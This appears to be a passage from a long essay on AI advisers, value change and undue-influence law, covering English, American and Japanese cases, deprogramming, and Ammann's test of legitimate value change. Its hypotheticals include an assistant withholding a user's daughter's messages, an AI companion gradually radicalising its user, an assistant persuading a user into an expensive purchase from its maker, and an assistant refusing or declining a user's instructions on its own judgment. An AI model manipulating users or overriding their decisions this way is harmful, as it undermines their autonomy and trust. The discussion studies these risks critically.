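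Lang calls the resulting difficulty the Anchoring Problem. An adviser that "drops anchor" holds the user to the values she started with, while one that "chases the horizon" adopts whatever she now says she aspires to. Suppose the adviser reminds a lapsed vegetarian of her ideals and she says they aren't hers. Lang offers three explanations. The adviser's models of her may have been wrong from the start, she may really have changed, or she may be disowning an ideal she still holds because living up to it is hard. Saying she never held the ideal suggests the first explanation, and saying she no longer holds it suggests the second, but either statement could also be an excuse.

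Lang's remedy is co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user owe each other reasons. The adviser asks the user when her view changed, what she felt at the time and whether she has met similar demands before. It asks for more justification when a change is abrupt, large and poorly explained than when it is small and clearly motivated. It can't veto her decisions or coerce her, but it can refuse to update its models until she has justified the change. Lang hasn't tested the design on users.

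In version B, when the acquaintance was wearing Ana down, such an adviser might have helped her see that she was about to act against her own judgment. It would probably misread version C. Lang treats inner conflict and a sense of self-betrayal as signs that a person still holds the old value, and estrangement from that value as a sign of real change. In September, Ana feels no conflict, speaks of her former concern for security as foreign to her, and can explain the change at length. Over the spring, each request was small enough for the adviser to accept with little justification, so by September its model of her aspirational self might already include the movement.

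Lang discusses outside influence and expects people with strong communities to be harder for an adviser to mislead. But none of the three explanations for a disowned value is that somebody else set out to change it. To consider that possibility in Ana's case, the adviser would have to ask who helped her arrive at her new reasons, and compare her with the record from January rather than with last month's update.

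## Allcard v Skinner and the law of undue influence

An adviser could ask who helped Ana arrive at her new reasons. English courts have long asked a similar question about suspicious gifts. In 1807 the Lord Chancellor, Lord Eldon, said that a court should look at "how the intention was produced". The doctrine of undue influence allows a court to set aside a gift, contract or will that someone obtained through improper pressure or abuse of a relationship. The doctrine is mainly about the person who received the money, whereas the Philipp case was about the bank that sent it. An agent can therefore be right to pay even if the recipient later has to give the money back.

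### Miss Allcard and the Sisters of the Poor

The leading English case on religious gifts concerns a woman who sincerely wanted to give. In *Allcard v Skinner*, the legal scholar Allen (2022) describes how Miss Allcard's priest introduced her to the Sisters of the Poor, an Anglican sisterhood in London, in 1868, when she was 26. Her wealthy father died that year. She joined in 1870 and accepted a vow of poverty and a rule of obedience. From 1871 she gave much of her inheritance to Miss Skinner, the head of the sisterhood, who spent it on the sisterhood's religious and charitable work. Miss Allcard left in 1879 to become a Roman Catholic, and in 1885 she sued for £10,171, which Allen estimates at about £1.3 million in 2020 money.

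Miss Allcard's lawyers argued that the sisterhood set out to replace each member's will with its superior's. Miss Skinner's lawyers replied that she had gained nothing personally, and that the money had gone to purposes Miss Allcard approved of.

The trial judge, Kekewich, ruled against Miss Allcard. He thought the decisive moment was when she first learned of the sisterhood's vows and rules. She had accepted them knowingly and had taken advice from her brother, a barrister, so Kekewich saw her later gifts as the result of a free decision. The Spectator reported in February 1887 that the evidence showed her to be unusually intelligent and well advised, though not by a lawyer of her own.

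The Court of Appeal disagreed later that year. Bowen, one of the judges, said the court had to examine Miss Allcard's condition when she made each gift. By then she was living under a rule that barred her from seeking outside advice without Miss Skinner's consent. She had said several times that she wanted to leave, and Miss Skinner had told her she was bound for life. The judges presumed that Miss Skinner, as her religious superior, had influence over her, and Miss Skinner could not show that the gifts were free of it.

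The court objected only that a person with great power over a believer had accepted nearly all her property when she had no proper chance to consult anyone else. The judges did not find that anyone had pressed Miss Allcard to join or to stay. Bowen wrote that people moved by religious feeling are "not the less free because they are enthusiasts". Lindley, another of the judges, accepted that she had chosen the life freely and was infatuated with it.

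Miss Allcard still recovered nothing. Her appeal covered only two gifts of railway stock, worth about £1,700, or 16 percent of her original claim. Miss Skinner still held the stock, but the court refused to order its return because Miss Allcard had waited six years after leaving to claim it. According to The Spectator, the first Catholic priest to guide her had talked her out of claiming, so the time she spent following another spiritual authority's advice counted against her.

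Kekewich had treated Allcard's acceptance of the vows much like a self-binding directive, so that her decision when she joined governed the gifts she made later. The Court of Appeal treated neither the vows nor her sincerity at the time of the gifts as decisive.

### From suspicion to proof

The House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001) sets out the modern procedure. In seven of the eight appeals, a wife had pledged her share of the family home as security for her husband's business debts and later said he had unduly influenced her. The bank then tried to take the house. Four of the wives won their appeals, but Mrs Etridge did not.

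Lawyers distinguish two kinds of undue influence. Actual undue influence is open pressure, such as an unlawful threat, and the person complaining must prove it. Presumed undue influence arises from a relationship in which one person relies on another. It may leave no evidence, because someone who trusts her adviser completely may agree to whatever he suggests without any persuasion.

To raise the presumption, the giver must show that she placed trust and confidence in the recipient, or that the recipient had gained ascendancy over her. The law assumes this influence in some relationships, including those between parent and child, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient. Allen adds religious advisers and their followers. Husband and wife are not included, because a large gift between spouses is not strange.

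The giver must also show that the transaction calls for an explanation. The House of Lords thought it would be absurd to presume that every child's Christmas present to a parent resulted from undue influence. It adopted Lindley's test from Allcard, under which a gift calls for an explanation if it is too large for friendship, charity or other ordinary motives to account for it.

If she shows both things, the recipient must produce evidence that she acted freely. The worse the transaction was for her, the stronger that evidence must be. If the recipient fails, the court usually orders rescission, which cancels the transaction and requires each side to return what it received.

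Recipients most often try to show that the giver had independent advice. But the House of Lords warned that a person may fully understand a gift and still be acting under someone else's influence. The court therefore has to ask whether the advice freed the giver from that influence, as well as whether it informed her. Ana's assistant never asked whether she was free of influence. Her calm answers in September strongly suggested that she understood what she was doing, but did little to show that she was acting independently.

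The table applies the procedure to Miss Allcard and to Ana, supposing that Ana later sued under English law to recover her gift.

| | Miss Allcard | Ana and the movement | Ana and the religious order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Presumed from Miss Skinner's position | Likely, given the suppers and her growing dependence | Likely, and presumed if the order gave her spiritual guidance |
| Need for explanation | Almost all her property | All her savings | All her savings |
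| Evidence that she acted freely | Her brother's advice before she joined, but no adequate advice when she gave | Warnings from her assistant | Her reading of critics and a spring of argument with her daughter |
| Likely result of a prompt claim | Gifts set aside | Gift set aside | Uncertain, but the order has a real answer |

The two versions of Ana look alike until the third row, where the court considers how each came to want what she wanted. The formal model of Bob's feed left out this history. Courts rarely have a full record of it, so they require an explanation from the recipient, who usually knows the most about what happened.

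The presumption makes some honest recipients return gifts. Suppose that 100 people sue over large gifts to recipients they trusted, and that manipulation lay behind 50 of the gifts. Direct evidence of manipulation survives in 10 of those 50 cases. Of the 50 honest recipients, 30 can show that the giver had independent advice. If givers always had to prove manipulation, only 10 of the 50 manipulated people would recover their money. With the presumption, all 50 recover it, but 20 honest recipients lose gifts that people gave them freely. The presumption would also protect fewer people if manipulators learned to arrange advice that looked independent.

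### Whether anyone has to have done wrong

A recipient can lose a gift without having behaved badly. In *Hammond v Osborn*, a 2002 appeal, Sir Martin Nourse complained that people still misunderstood this, and quoted a statement from the Allcard case that a wrongful act by the recipient is not the court's reason for intervening. In *Pesticcio v Huet and others*, reported in Estates Gazette, the woman who received the gift stressed that nobody had accused her of wrongdoing. She lost anyway, because the doctrine rests on a public policy against letting a recipient's influence work to the giver's disadvantage.

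An Australian case went further. Allen recounts that a follower of Hare Krishna read religious texts about giving and gave her family home, worth 87,000 Australian dollars, to the founders of a Hare Krishna community. They had told her that the gift was too large and that she had misunderstood what the community meant by giving. The court still set the gift aside because it was large and imprudent, and because the court did not think her decision was fully voluntary.

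That ruling is hard to defend if the purpose of the doctrine is to stop people from exploiting others, since the recipients had argued against their own interests. It makes more sense if the purpose is to protect a giver whose judgment was impaired, whoever or whatever impaired it. But on that view, devotion itself seems to be an impairment, which Bowen was careful not to say. Allen criticizes modern courts for neglecting this difficulty. In a 2018 English case, for example, a man who had left a Hasidic Jewish sect successfully challenged a mortgage agreement he had signed as a member, and the court gave little attention to his beliefs at the time. Someone who gives freely and later loses her faith for unrelated reasons could use the same argument to take back her gift.

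### Pressure without trust

American law can address undue influence by people who have no relationship of trust with their target. In 1964, police in California arrested a schoolteacher named Donald Odorizzi on charges of homosexual activity, which prosecutors could not sustain. By his account, he had gone about forty hours without sleep when his superintendent and principal came to his apartment. They said they wanted to help him, and that if he did not resign at once, the school district would dismiss him and publicize the case. He resigned and later sued to undo the resignation.

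In *Odorizzi v Bloomfield School District* (1966), a California appeal court found no relationship of special trust between the teacher and his employers, but held that he could cancel his resignation if his account was true. The court looked for an unusually susceptible person and excessive pressure. It listed seven signs of such pressure: an unusual time, an unusual place, a demand to finish at once, heavy emphasis on the dangers of delay, several persuaders against one person, no adviser on that person's side, and claims that there is no time to consult one.

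These signs fit version B of Ana's story fairly well, because the acquaintance kept pressing her at home while she was alone. She soon regretted paying and could have sued the following week.

They fit version C badly, because the movement spent nine months persuading Ana and never needed to hurry her. A later California statute on the abuse of elderly and dependent adults, in force since 2014, covers slower methods. It requires courts to consider the victim's vulnerability, the influencer's apparent authority, the tactics used and the fairness of the result. The tactics include using affection and controlling the victim's contact with other people. In judging fairness, a court may consider how far the result departs from what the victim previously intended.

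The statute therefore treats Ana's earlier wishes as evidence without making them binding. But it defines undue influence as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and produces an unfair result. The movement could reply that it convinced Ana without overcoming her will.

### Wills and the person who is truly convinced

In English law, that reply works better against a challenge to a will than against a challenge to a gift. *Modernising Wills Law* (2025), the Law Commission's summary of its proposals for law reform in England and Wales, explains that undue influence over a will requires coercion. Coercion is pressure that overpowers someone's mind without convincing them that they want what the will provides. Whoever challenges the will must prove coercion without the help of a presumption.

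Suppose Ana keeps her savings but makes a will leaving everything to the movement. If she dies still devoted to it, her daughter has almost no case, because the movement convinced her. The more completely a person's values have changed, the harder their will is to challenge. If Ana had instead given the movement the same money in September, a court might have presumed undue influence.

There are reasons to treat wills differently. A will takes nothing from the person while she is alive, and she can revoke it. The Law Commission also defends testamentary freedom, the right to choose one's heirs, arguing that people are usually the best judges of what they owe their families and friends. But when a dispute over a will begins, the main witness is dead. The persuasion often happened in private, and the person who knows most about it may be the one who inherits.

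The Law Commission therefore recommends allowing courts to infer undue influence from evidence that gives reasonable grounds to suspect it. A judge would have to consider factors including any relationship of influence, the suspected person's conduct and the circumstances in which the will was made. If the court drew the inference, those defending the will would have to show that undue influence probably did not occur and that the will reflected the person's "own freely formed intentions".

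This would mainly change who has to prove what. It might also help a captured person's family, depending on how courts interpreted "freely formed". An intention can be sincere without being freely formed, but a judge who still looked for coercion might not find any if the person had been won over through a year of pleasant suppers.

Another of the proposals could make value change harder to detect. The present test of mental capacity to make a will, set in 1870, requires that no disorder of the mind has distorted the person's affections. The Law Commission would replace it with the test in the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which asks whether someone can understand, remember and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision. The Commission acknowledges that some people whose illness has changed their feelings and values might fail the old test but pass the new one.

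The Law Commission also wants to abolish the rule that marriage automatically cancels a will. Under this rule, someone can marry a vulnerable person, cancelling her existing will, and inherit most of her estate. She may not know that marrying has this effect, and she may have the mental capacity to marry but not to make a new will. A manipulator can therefore undo a person's earlier instructions without asking her to change them, much as the movement could weaken Ana's directive by having her replace a witness.

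None of this is law yet. The justice minister, Sackman, welcomed the work when it appeared in May 2025 (*Government response to the Law Commission report Making a Will*). In June 2026, she told Parliament that the government would respond "in due course" (Hansard, *Modernising Wills*, 2026). Rose reported on 3 November that there was still no formal response (*Peers pressure government over electronic wills inaction*, 2026). A House of Lords committee had written to complain about the delay, though its letter was mainly about electronic wills.

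### A promise never to ask for the money back

A manipulator who knows that gifts can be undone has a reason to make the giver sign away her right to challenge them. This happened in a Japanese case involving the Unification Church, officially the Family Federation for World Peace and Unification, as described in the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning a case in which the court ruled that an agreement* (2024).

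She was born in 1929 and lost a sister in childhood. Her mother-in-law had killed herself, one of her daughters had divorced, and her husband became seriously ill in 2005. Around that time she began to study the church's teachings, which held that resentful spirits cause illness, accidents and divorce, and that donations can free a family from them. Between 2005 and 2009 she gave just over 100 million yen. She also sold land for about 73 million yen, gave some of the proceeds to the church and deposited the rest with an organization of its followers. The organization passed about 21 million yen of the deposit to the church and paid her about 30 million for living expenses and other purposes.

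In August 2015 she told her eldest daughter about the donations, then told a church member she had done so. In November, when she was 86, church members drafted a document in which she promised never to seek her money back, in or out of court. One of them drove her to a notary, who certified it. Another member filmed her confirming that she did not want a refund. Six months later, doctors found she needed a guardian because of Alzheimer's. She sued in 2017 and died in 2021, and her eldest daughter continued the case.

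Two lower courts rejected the claim. On 11 July 2024, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the High Court's decision and held that the promise was void as contrary to public policy. The judges considered the woman's age, her isolation and ten years of psychological influence by the church. They noted that church followers had arranged the whole agreement, and that she had received nothing for giving up her only means of recovering her losses.

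The Supreme Court also told the High Court to reconsider whether the church had solicited the donations illegally. The High Court had looked for specific threats and found none, but it now had to examine all the circumstances together, including how hard the solicitation had made it for the woman to decide properly and how far the donations threatened her standard of living. In December 2025, the High Court found the solicitation illegal and awarded more than 64 million yen, according to NHK's *Tokyo court orders former Unification Church to pay damages over large donations* (2025). The donations had left the woman living on about 90,000 yen a month and borrowing from acquaintances.

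In a statement on the day of the judgment, the church, the Family Federation for World Peace and Unification (2024), objected that the Supreme Court had put a predetermined conclusion above private autonomy and the lower courts' findings of fact. Bitter Winter's *Judicial Neutrality Optional*, a hostile commentary on the High Court's decision, argues that the woman gave voluntarily and signed the document because she expected trouble in her family. It accuses the eldest daughter of isolating her mother and keeping her from the younger daughter who had introduced her to the church.

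That accusation shows why a court can't simply trust the relatives, since a daughter who expects to inherit may also be a source of influence. But it isn't a reason to enforce the woman's promise not to sue. If she was as sure of her donations as the church said, she didn't need the document, because she could just choose not to sue. It could only be used against her if she later changed her mind, or against her heirs.

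The ruling has limits as a precedent for people like Ana. The judges gave weight to the fact that the woman was found to need a guardian six months after her promise, whereas Ana is healthy. The church's position in Japan had also become exceptional. Jiji Press' *Japan Top Court Finalizes Dissolution Order for Unification Church* reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld an order dissolving the church as a religious corporation because of its wrongful conduct.

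### What an assistant could take from this

The law of undue influence lets a court cancel a choice without deciding which values are the person's true ones. If a judge returned the 400,000 euros to Ana, the judge would have decided only that the first gift did not come about fairly. Ana could talk to someone independent and then give the money to the movement again. An assistant that uses idealized preferences has to predict what she would conclude after reflection, whereas a court lets her decide. Returning the money would also leave her beliefs and friendships alone, unlike a court order to remove someone from a group.

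The doctrine isn't neutral between values, though, because which motives count as ordinary depends on the society. English society in 1887 was so suspicious of sisterhoods that Allen thinks Miss Skinner was very unlikely to win. An assistant that looked for departures from ordinary motives would question a gift to an unpopular faith more readily than an extravagant wedding.

The doctrine respects autonomy largely because the giver herself usually brings the case. Ana would not sue a religious order she was glad to have joined, so the law would leave her alone. The captured Ana wouldn't sue either, so the law would not help her until she left the movement. Allen counts only five reported English cases of religious undue influence since 1900. Many donors were surely content, but there would also be few cases if captured people rarely sued.

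An assistant that refused the September transfer would therefore go well beyond what the court did for Miss Allcard. It would overrule an owner who wanted the gift to go ahead, and it could not question the woman from the choir under oath. A court can shift the burden to the recipient, who must then explain herself or lose the money, but an assistant can usually demand an explanation only from Ana.

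Ana's assistant could still improve its check by testing for independence. Under the *Etridge* rules, a bank can protect itself by having a solicitor explain the transaction to the wife face to face, without her husband present. The assistant could likewise ask Ana to discuss the transfer alone with someone who has no connection to the movement and nothing to inherit. Lord Bingham, one of the judges in *Etridge*, thought the required steps would virtually eliminate the risk that a husband had misled his wife but only reduce the risk that he had overborne her. The same limit could apply to Ana, who by September might repeat the movement's reasoning to any adviser she met.

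The assistant could also keep evidence. Claims of undue influence often fail because nobody outside the relationship saw what happened. The assistant could record, with dates, how often Ana went to the suppers, when she stopped seeing old friends and whom she consulted before the transfer. This record would help Ana if she left the movement, or her daughter after Ana's death. It would also help the religious order by showing that Ana had heard the case against her gift. It would need strong privacy protection, because it would describe her life in detail and others could use it against her.

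The captured Ana might tell the assistant to delete this record or discard any warnings about the movement. The Japanese ruling suggests treating such instructions more strictly than the payment. They give her no benefit that she could not get by ignoring the warnings, and they remove a protection that only a later Ana would want. An assistant could carry out the transfer and still decline to destroy the means of challenging it. This would do very little harm to the Ana who joined the religious order. The assistant would also give less weight to any confirmation that the recipient had drafted, filmed or arranged.

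Even good evidence may come after the recipient has spent the money. The sisterhood had spent most of Miss Allcard's before she left, and the movement could do the same with Ana's. A relationship of trust may also be hard to prove if the influence came from someone other than the recipient, as it would if a stranger's videos had persuaded Ana to give everything to a charity that had never contacted her. Rights to withdraw within a fixed period avoid some of these problems, because the person doesn't have to prove how anyone influenced her.

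### When the assistant is the influence

Legal scholars have begun to ask whether the doctrine could apply to AI systems that influence their users. Paterson and Bant (2026), in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, point out that courts have generally applied it to influence between humans, and that AI is not sentient. Users may rely on an assistant's expertise and its detailed knowledge of them much as they would on a human adviser's. But an assistant owns nothing and can't be sued, so any claim would have to be against the company behind it.

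Marks (2026), in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, argues that the company deploying a system can owe its users fiduciary duties, the strict duties of loyalty that trustees and solicitors owe. The duties would arise from what the particular system undertook to do, and the company could not escape them through standard terms of service. Marks thinks courts can recognise these duties without new legislation, because they have always identified fiduciary relationships by examining the facts.

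If courts accepted this, the procedure from *Etridge* would fit some cases well. Suppose Ana's assistant, which she had trusted for years, persuaded her to pay its maker 50,000 euros for a lifetime subscription. She could point to her trust and to a purchase that calls for an explanation, and the company would have to show that she had decided freely. It would be well placed to do so because it would hold the conversation logs. The payment to the movement is different, because the assistant's maker neither persuaded her nor received the money. A fiduciary duty might still make the company answerable for the assistant's part in it, such as holding back her daughter's messages.

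Legislation may address some of the same conduct as the law of undue influence. *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques*, a journal article on contract law, notes that the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act prohibits certain kinds of manipulation by AI, but that the ban does not apply in the United Kingdom. It examines whether contracts that people sign there because of such manipulation are valid. Where manipulation is illegal, a court may still have to decide what happens to the contract.

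Some influence never leads to a contract or a gift. Tech Policy Press' *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection from Chatbot Harms* describes an AI companion that gradually reinforces one ideology until its user's political views become more intolerant, and finds significant gaps in how the law covers such cases. The doctrine of undue influence could not fill those gaps, because there is no transaction to cancel. It would not have helped Ana in the spring either, when she was giving up her old friends but had not yet given away much money.

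## Katz v Superior Court: parents who sought to reverse their children's conversion

The law of undue influence does little for a family while the convert is still devoted, because the convert won't sue. In the 1970s, some American parents acted sooner by asking judges to make them conservators of their adult children. A conservator is someone a court puts in charge of an adult who can't manage alone. The parents then had their children "deprogrammed", which meant keeping them in one place while former members and others argued them out of their new faith. *Deprogramming Cults Fight Back*, a June 1977 report in Christianity Today, put the number of converts removed this way in the scores and possibly the hundreds. Unlike patients with self-binding directives, these converts had not agreed to it in advance.

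### Five converts before a judge

In March 1977, the parents of five Unification Church members asked a San Francisco judge for thirty days' custody of them. The members were four women and a man, aged 21 to 26. The appeal judgment, *Katz v. Superior Court* (Sims, 1977), summarizes a hearing that lasted more than two weeks and filled almost 1,700 pages.

California law allowed courts to appoint a conservator for anyone who, because of age, illness, addiction or any "other cause", could not care for himself or his property. It also covered anyone "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons". The parents relied mainly on the second ground because their children could feed and clothe themselves.

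Barbara Underwood's father testified that she had been curious and critical before she joined the church, but that after four years in it she seemed childlike and artificially cheerful, and her voice was higher. He agreed that she looked healthy. Two former members described days of group activity from 7 a.m. until about 1 a.m., with little sleep and no time alone. They said members learned to treat any doubt as a fault in themselves.

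A psychiatrist interviewed the five for the parents, for a little over an hour each. He reported poor memory, a limited vocabulary and a childlike smile in response to both friendly and hostile remarks. He attributed these symptoms to "coercive persuasion", the professional term for what most people called brainwashing, but conceded that Underwood had no standard psychiatric diagnosis. A psychologist thought the converts' drawings resembled those of prisoners of war. She said the only suitable therapy was offered at a centre in Arizona, whose director was one of the two former members who testified for the parents.

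The converts all said that they wanted to stay and that nobody had restrained them. One of them, Leslie Brown, had left the group, thought about it for four days and gone back. The converts admitted that recruiters had not mentioned the church at first. Their psychiatrist called coercive persuasion speculative unless it involved drugs, hypnosis, captivity or some greater fear, and said that what the parents' experts described usually accompanies religious devotion. Their psychologist gave them three tests that he said would reveal the symptoms of a former prisoner of war, and found no such symptoms.

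The judge granted the parents custody without saying which facts he thought they had proved. He said he could see the love of a parent for a child, and added, "I don't even have to go beyond that". The parents' love was good evidence of their motives, but it had no bearing on whether anyone had manipulated their children.

### Why the Court of Appeal set the orders aside

Four days later, the Court of Appeal barred the parents from using anyone to change the converts' beliefs while it considered the case, but deprogrammers had already started work. Within three weeks of the custody order, Underwood, Brown and Jacqueline Katz had signed documents withdrawing their opposition. Underwood's lawyers told the court they could not find out whether she had signed freely. Her parents had said the same about her joining the church. The court dismissed the three women's petitions and decided the case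 for the other two, John Hovard and Jan Kaplan.

Sims gave three reasons for ruling in their favour. The first was that the phrase about artful or designing persons was too vague to justify taking away an adult's freedom. It might work for property, where a court can measure the loss. But everyone meets artful persons, such as advertisers and salesmen, and people don't agree on a religious truth that a court could use to measure deceit. Someone thinking of joining a church could not know whether a judge would later put him in another person's custody for it.

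The second reason was that California had a separate law for compulsory psychiatric treatment, with stronger safeguards. It allowed long-term control only of people who were "gravely disabled", meaning unable to provide for their own food, clothing or shelter. If the parents believed that brainwashing had made their children ill, they had to meet that law's requirements. Sims wrote that requiring less would "license kidnaping for the purpose of thought control".

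The third was religious freedom, because a judge who asks whether faith or coercive persuasion led someone to a new way of life is already questioning that faith.

The parents lost because they would not have been entitled to the remedy they sought even if their suspicion of manipulation had been correct. The court did not find that the five were free of manipulation. Sims accepted that reasonable people could differ about the experts' theory, and that the experts' testimony, if believed, supported the trial judge's conclusion.

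Sims also assumed there might be a difference between preserving a person's property and restraining the person. A new version of the statute, in force from July 1977, made a similar distinction. It allowed custody only of people who could not meet their basic physical needs, but let a court appoint someone to manage the property of an adult who was substantially unable to resist fraud or undue influence. Under those rules, Ana's daughter could not have had her mother deprogrammed. She might have persuaded a court to protect the savings, though one reckless gift alone would not have been enough evidence.

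### Why the convert cannot refute the charge

The parents' case rested partly on their children's new values. They reasoned that their children had changed so much that someone must have changed them, and that a manipulated person would also insist on having chosen freely. Underwood's father thought she had a mind of her own but that it was "controlled like someone under hypnosis". On that view, her calm, cheerfulness and loyalty to the church were all signs that she was being controlled.

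Suppose a protector thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a given convert has been captured, and that 95 percent of captured converts and 95 percent of sincere ones would protest if their parents took them away. A protest should then leave the estimate at 50 percent, because it is equally likely either way. Suppose the protector instead raises the estimate to 80 percent after each protest. The estimates across all converts must still average 50 percent, so the estimate for the few who don't protest would have to be below zero. That is impossible, so the protector cannot consistently treat such a common reaction as such strong evidence of capture.

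The protector may also count a convert's later agreement as proof. Underwood said after her deprogramming that she had been "definitely under mind control". Hovard, whom the parents' psychiatrist had called the most disturbed of the five, went back to the church and said, "Deprogramming is brainwashing!" Someone who believes in mind control can take Underwood's statement as a sign of recovery and Hovard's as a sign of continuing illness.

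The theory could still be true, since captured people would protest too. But evidence has to come from somewhere other than the convert's opinion of her own freedom. Brown's four days away, the lack of sleep and the recruiters' silence about the church are all some evidence.

The church taught its members to reason in the same way. In an interview with the broadcaster Studs Terkel, *Barbara and Betty Underwood discuss their book “Hostage to Heaven”* (1979), Barbara Underwood recalled thinking that Satan had possessed both the people who left after deprogramming and their parents.

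A method that disregards the convert's answers can be used against almost anyone. Christianity Today reported that Ted Patrick, who pioneered deprogramming, had tried it on a 28-year-old member of an Episcopal church in Houston. The man's mother, a Baptist, had hired Patrick, who said the church was on his list of 5,000 cults. In Oklahoma City, a 22-year-old member of an Old Catholic monastery sued twelve people, including his parents, over an attempt to deprogram him. His is the real case most like that of the Ana who joined a religious order.

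Some converts had no chance to answer. In *A Diagnostic that America Does Not Need*, a man who followed Moon for more than seven years recounts being held captive for a month under a conservatorship. The judge who declared him mentally incompetent had never met or spoken to him.

Parents also have trouble discovering that they have deprogrammed a sincere convert by mistake. If deprogramming can persuade sincere converts as well as manipulated ones, both will thank their parents afterwards, and the parents will believe they rescued them.

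### What former members could claim

Underwood's account of her four years in the Unification Church strongly supports the parents' case. She told Terkel that she first went to a workshop in 1972, looking for a community with ideals, and did not know that the church ran it. As a member she sold flowers for 18 to 20 hours a day and slept about three. She was in about nine major accidents because drivers fell asleep, and she kept working on a fractured leg. She estimated that she had raised a quarter of a million dollars. She doubted her own worth but never the group. Her testimony to a judge in those years would not have revealed this, because she would have defended the church.

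Her view of her membership was not typical of people who left. *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts*, a 1983 study of 66 former members, found that most were still notably loyal to the church and its beliefs. Those who had been deprogrammed were more negative, and had themselves coerced other members to leave. The sociologist Stuart Wright compared 45 people who had left such groups voluntarily with 45 current members. According to a *Book Review* (1991) of his monograph, he found almost no accusations of brainwashing. Deprogrammers may have taught people to describe their past negatively. But parents may also have intervened in the worst cases, while the members least under a group's control could leave on their own. Neither comparison can separate these explanations, because nobody assigned members to deprogramming at random.

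In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (Mosk, 1988), California's highest court considered what former members could claim from the church. The opinion describes how two recruiters met David Molko, a 27-year-old law graduate, at a San Francisco bus stop. He asked whether they had a religious connection, and they said no. He spent twelve days in lectures and group activities before a member told him that the group belonged to the Unification Church. He was angry but stayed, and later gave it $6,000. Recruiters hid the same fact from 19-year-old Tracy Leal for 22 days. Deprogrammers hired by their parents eventually seized each of them in the street and persuaded them to leave the church.

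The church argued that it had cured its deception by telling Molko and Leal the truth before they formally joined. They replied that by then its indoctrination had made them incapable of refusing. The court voted six to one to let them take their claims for fraud and emotional distress to trial, along with Molko's claim that the church had obtained his gift through undue influence. It rejected Leal's claim for false imprisonment. She had stayed because she feared that her family would go to hell if she left, and the constitution protects threats of divine punishment as religious speech. The court did not decide whether brainwashing exists, but the disagreement among experts was enough to justify a trial.

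Mosk thought this was consistent with the Katz ruling. Damages for fraud don't remove anyone from a church, and no court would have to decide whether the plaintiffs' former faith was real, because the plaintiffs agreed that it had been. He considered legalizing deprogramming instead, but rejected that because it would burden religion more heavily. He also distinguished a novice who knowingly enters a monastery from someone whom recruiters tricked into an equally intense regime.

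The dissenting judge, Anderson, answered that the church had already conceded the lie for purposes of the motion. The main question at trial would therefore be whether Molko's conversion was genuine, which the Katz court had said judges must not ask. Isolation, guilt and hard work are common in monasteries too. Molko had also shown some independence by once threatening to hit a member who was following him and by continuing to doubt that Moon was the Messiah. Anderson was right that incapacity would be hard to prove. But a court can establish, without judging any doctrine, that recruiters hid their identity, and the majority wanted to discourage that conduct.

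Later courts were wary of the brainwashing part of such claims. In 1989, an appeal court rejected a brainwashing claim against the Hare Krishna movement because its members had not physically restrained the young woman, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Krishnas Did Not Brainwash Cypress Girl, Court Rules*. Freedom of Belief's *The Fall of “Brainwashing” Theories in the Late Twentieth Century*, a history hostile to such theories, reports that another judge excluded testimony from Margaret Singer, one of Molko's experts, as unscientific.

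### Judging the process of change

Nora Ammann proposes judging a value change by how far the person directed it and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Her test doesn't depend on whether the new value is good. In one of her examples in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love jazz because she joins a cult that reveres it and uses psychological techniques and drugs on its members. Both end up with the same value, so Ammann looks for the difference in how they acquired it.

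In her third example, Finley becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation system supplies one video after another. Nobody coerces Finley, but the system serves its company's interests and may encourage compulsive viewing. Ammann finds this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. The table extends her test to the cases above.

| Change | Did the person direct it? | Could the person stop or reverse it? | Legitimate? |
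|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel's love of jazz | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Elsa's love of jazz | Barely, after the first meetings | Barely | No |
| Finley's love of jazz | Partly | Partly | Unclear |
| Underwood's conversion | She sought a community, but recruiters hid which one | Nobody locked her in, but she had learned to distrust her doubts | Probably not |
| Brown's return to the church | She chose it after four days away | She had already left once | Unclear |
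| A novice's growing devotion under a vow of obedience | Yes, at the start | Less easily as time passes | Unclear |
| Deprogramming in custody | No | No | No |

Deprogramming fails the test even when it restores values that the person held for years. If Ana's daughter locked her in a house until she gave up the movement, Ana would have undergone two illegitimate changes, the first through manipulation and the second through confinement. Under the test, a protector therefore has no general permission to reverse a change that manipulation caused.

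A reader of Ammann's sequence objected that some acceptable changes can't be interrupted, just as it may be dangerous to stop halfway across a hanging bridge. A person might approve of such a change both beforehand and on reflection. Ammann saw the appeal of this but, like Carlsmith, doubted that a person has only one idealized self to consult. She admitted that her test would rule out some good changes, such as making everyone peaceful at the press of a button. Underwood approved of her deprogramming only afterwards, so even the objector's standard would not clearly justify it.

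The test is least clear when someone is deceived at first but later affirms the result knowing the facts, as Molko did on his twelfth day and Ana did in September. It has no standard for how much freedom at the end makes up for deception at the beginning. Ammann presents it as a starting point and planned to try it on parenting and education, where adults shape children's values before the children can direct much themselves.

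It does distinguish the two Anas better than their answers in September do. The Ana who joined the order tried the life before committing to it, whereas the other Ana didn't know at first who was hosting the suppers she attended. An assistant could at least avoid making the process worse, for example by refusing to withhold her daughter's messages.

The second danger Ammann describes is that AI will prevent legitimate changes in people's values. She argues that a society would be authoritarian if it systematically or arbitrarily kept people from pursuits that might change their values. Anyone who wants the freedom to follow such pursuits has reason to grant it to others. People also need room to change their minds because they have often been wrong about what matters.

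The parents in San Francisco blocked change openly, but an assistant might block it without refusing any request. In Ammann's example, George asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If it suggests only hobbies that suit his current values, he may never encounter anything that could give him new ones. Similarly, an assistant that relied on Ana's values from January might never mention the religious order to her. Unlike Hovard, who knew what the court had taken from him and could appeal, Ana would not know there was anything to object to.

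## Cooling-off periods and weighing whether an act can be undone

The parents in San Francisco needed a judge to find that their children's faith was not really their own. A cooling-off period is a fixed time before a decision takes effect, or during which a person can withdraw it. It requires no such finding, because it applies to everyone who makes that kind of decision, whatever their reasons. Someone who still wants the same thing at the end can have it.

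### Withdrawing after the act

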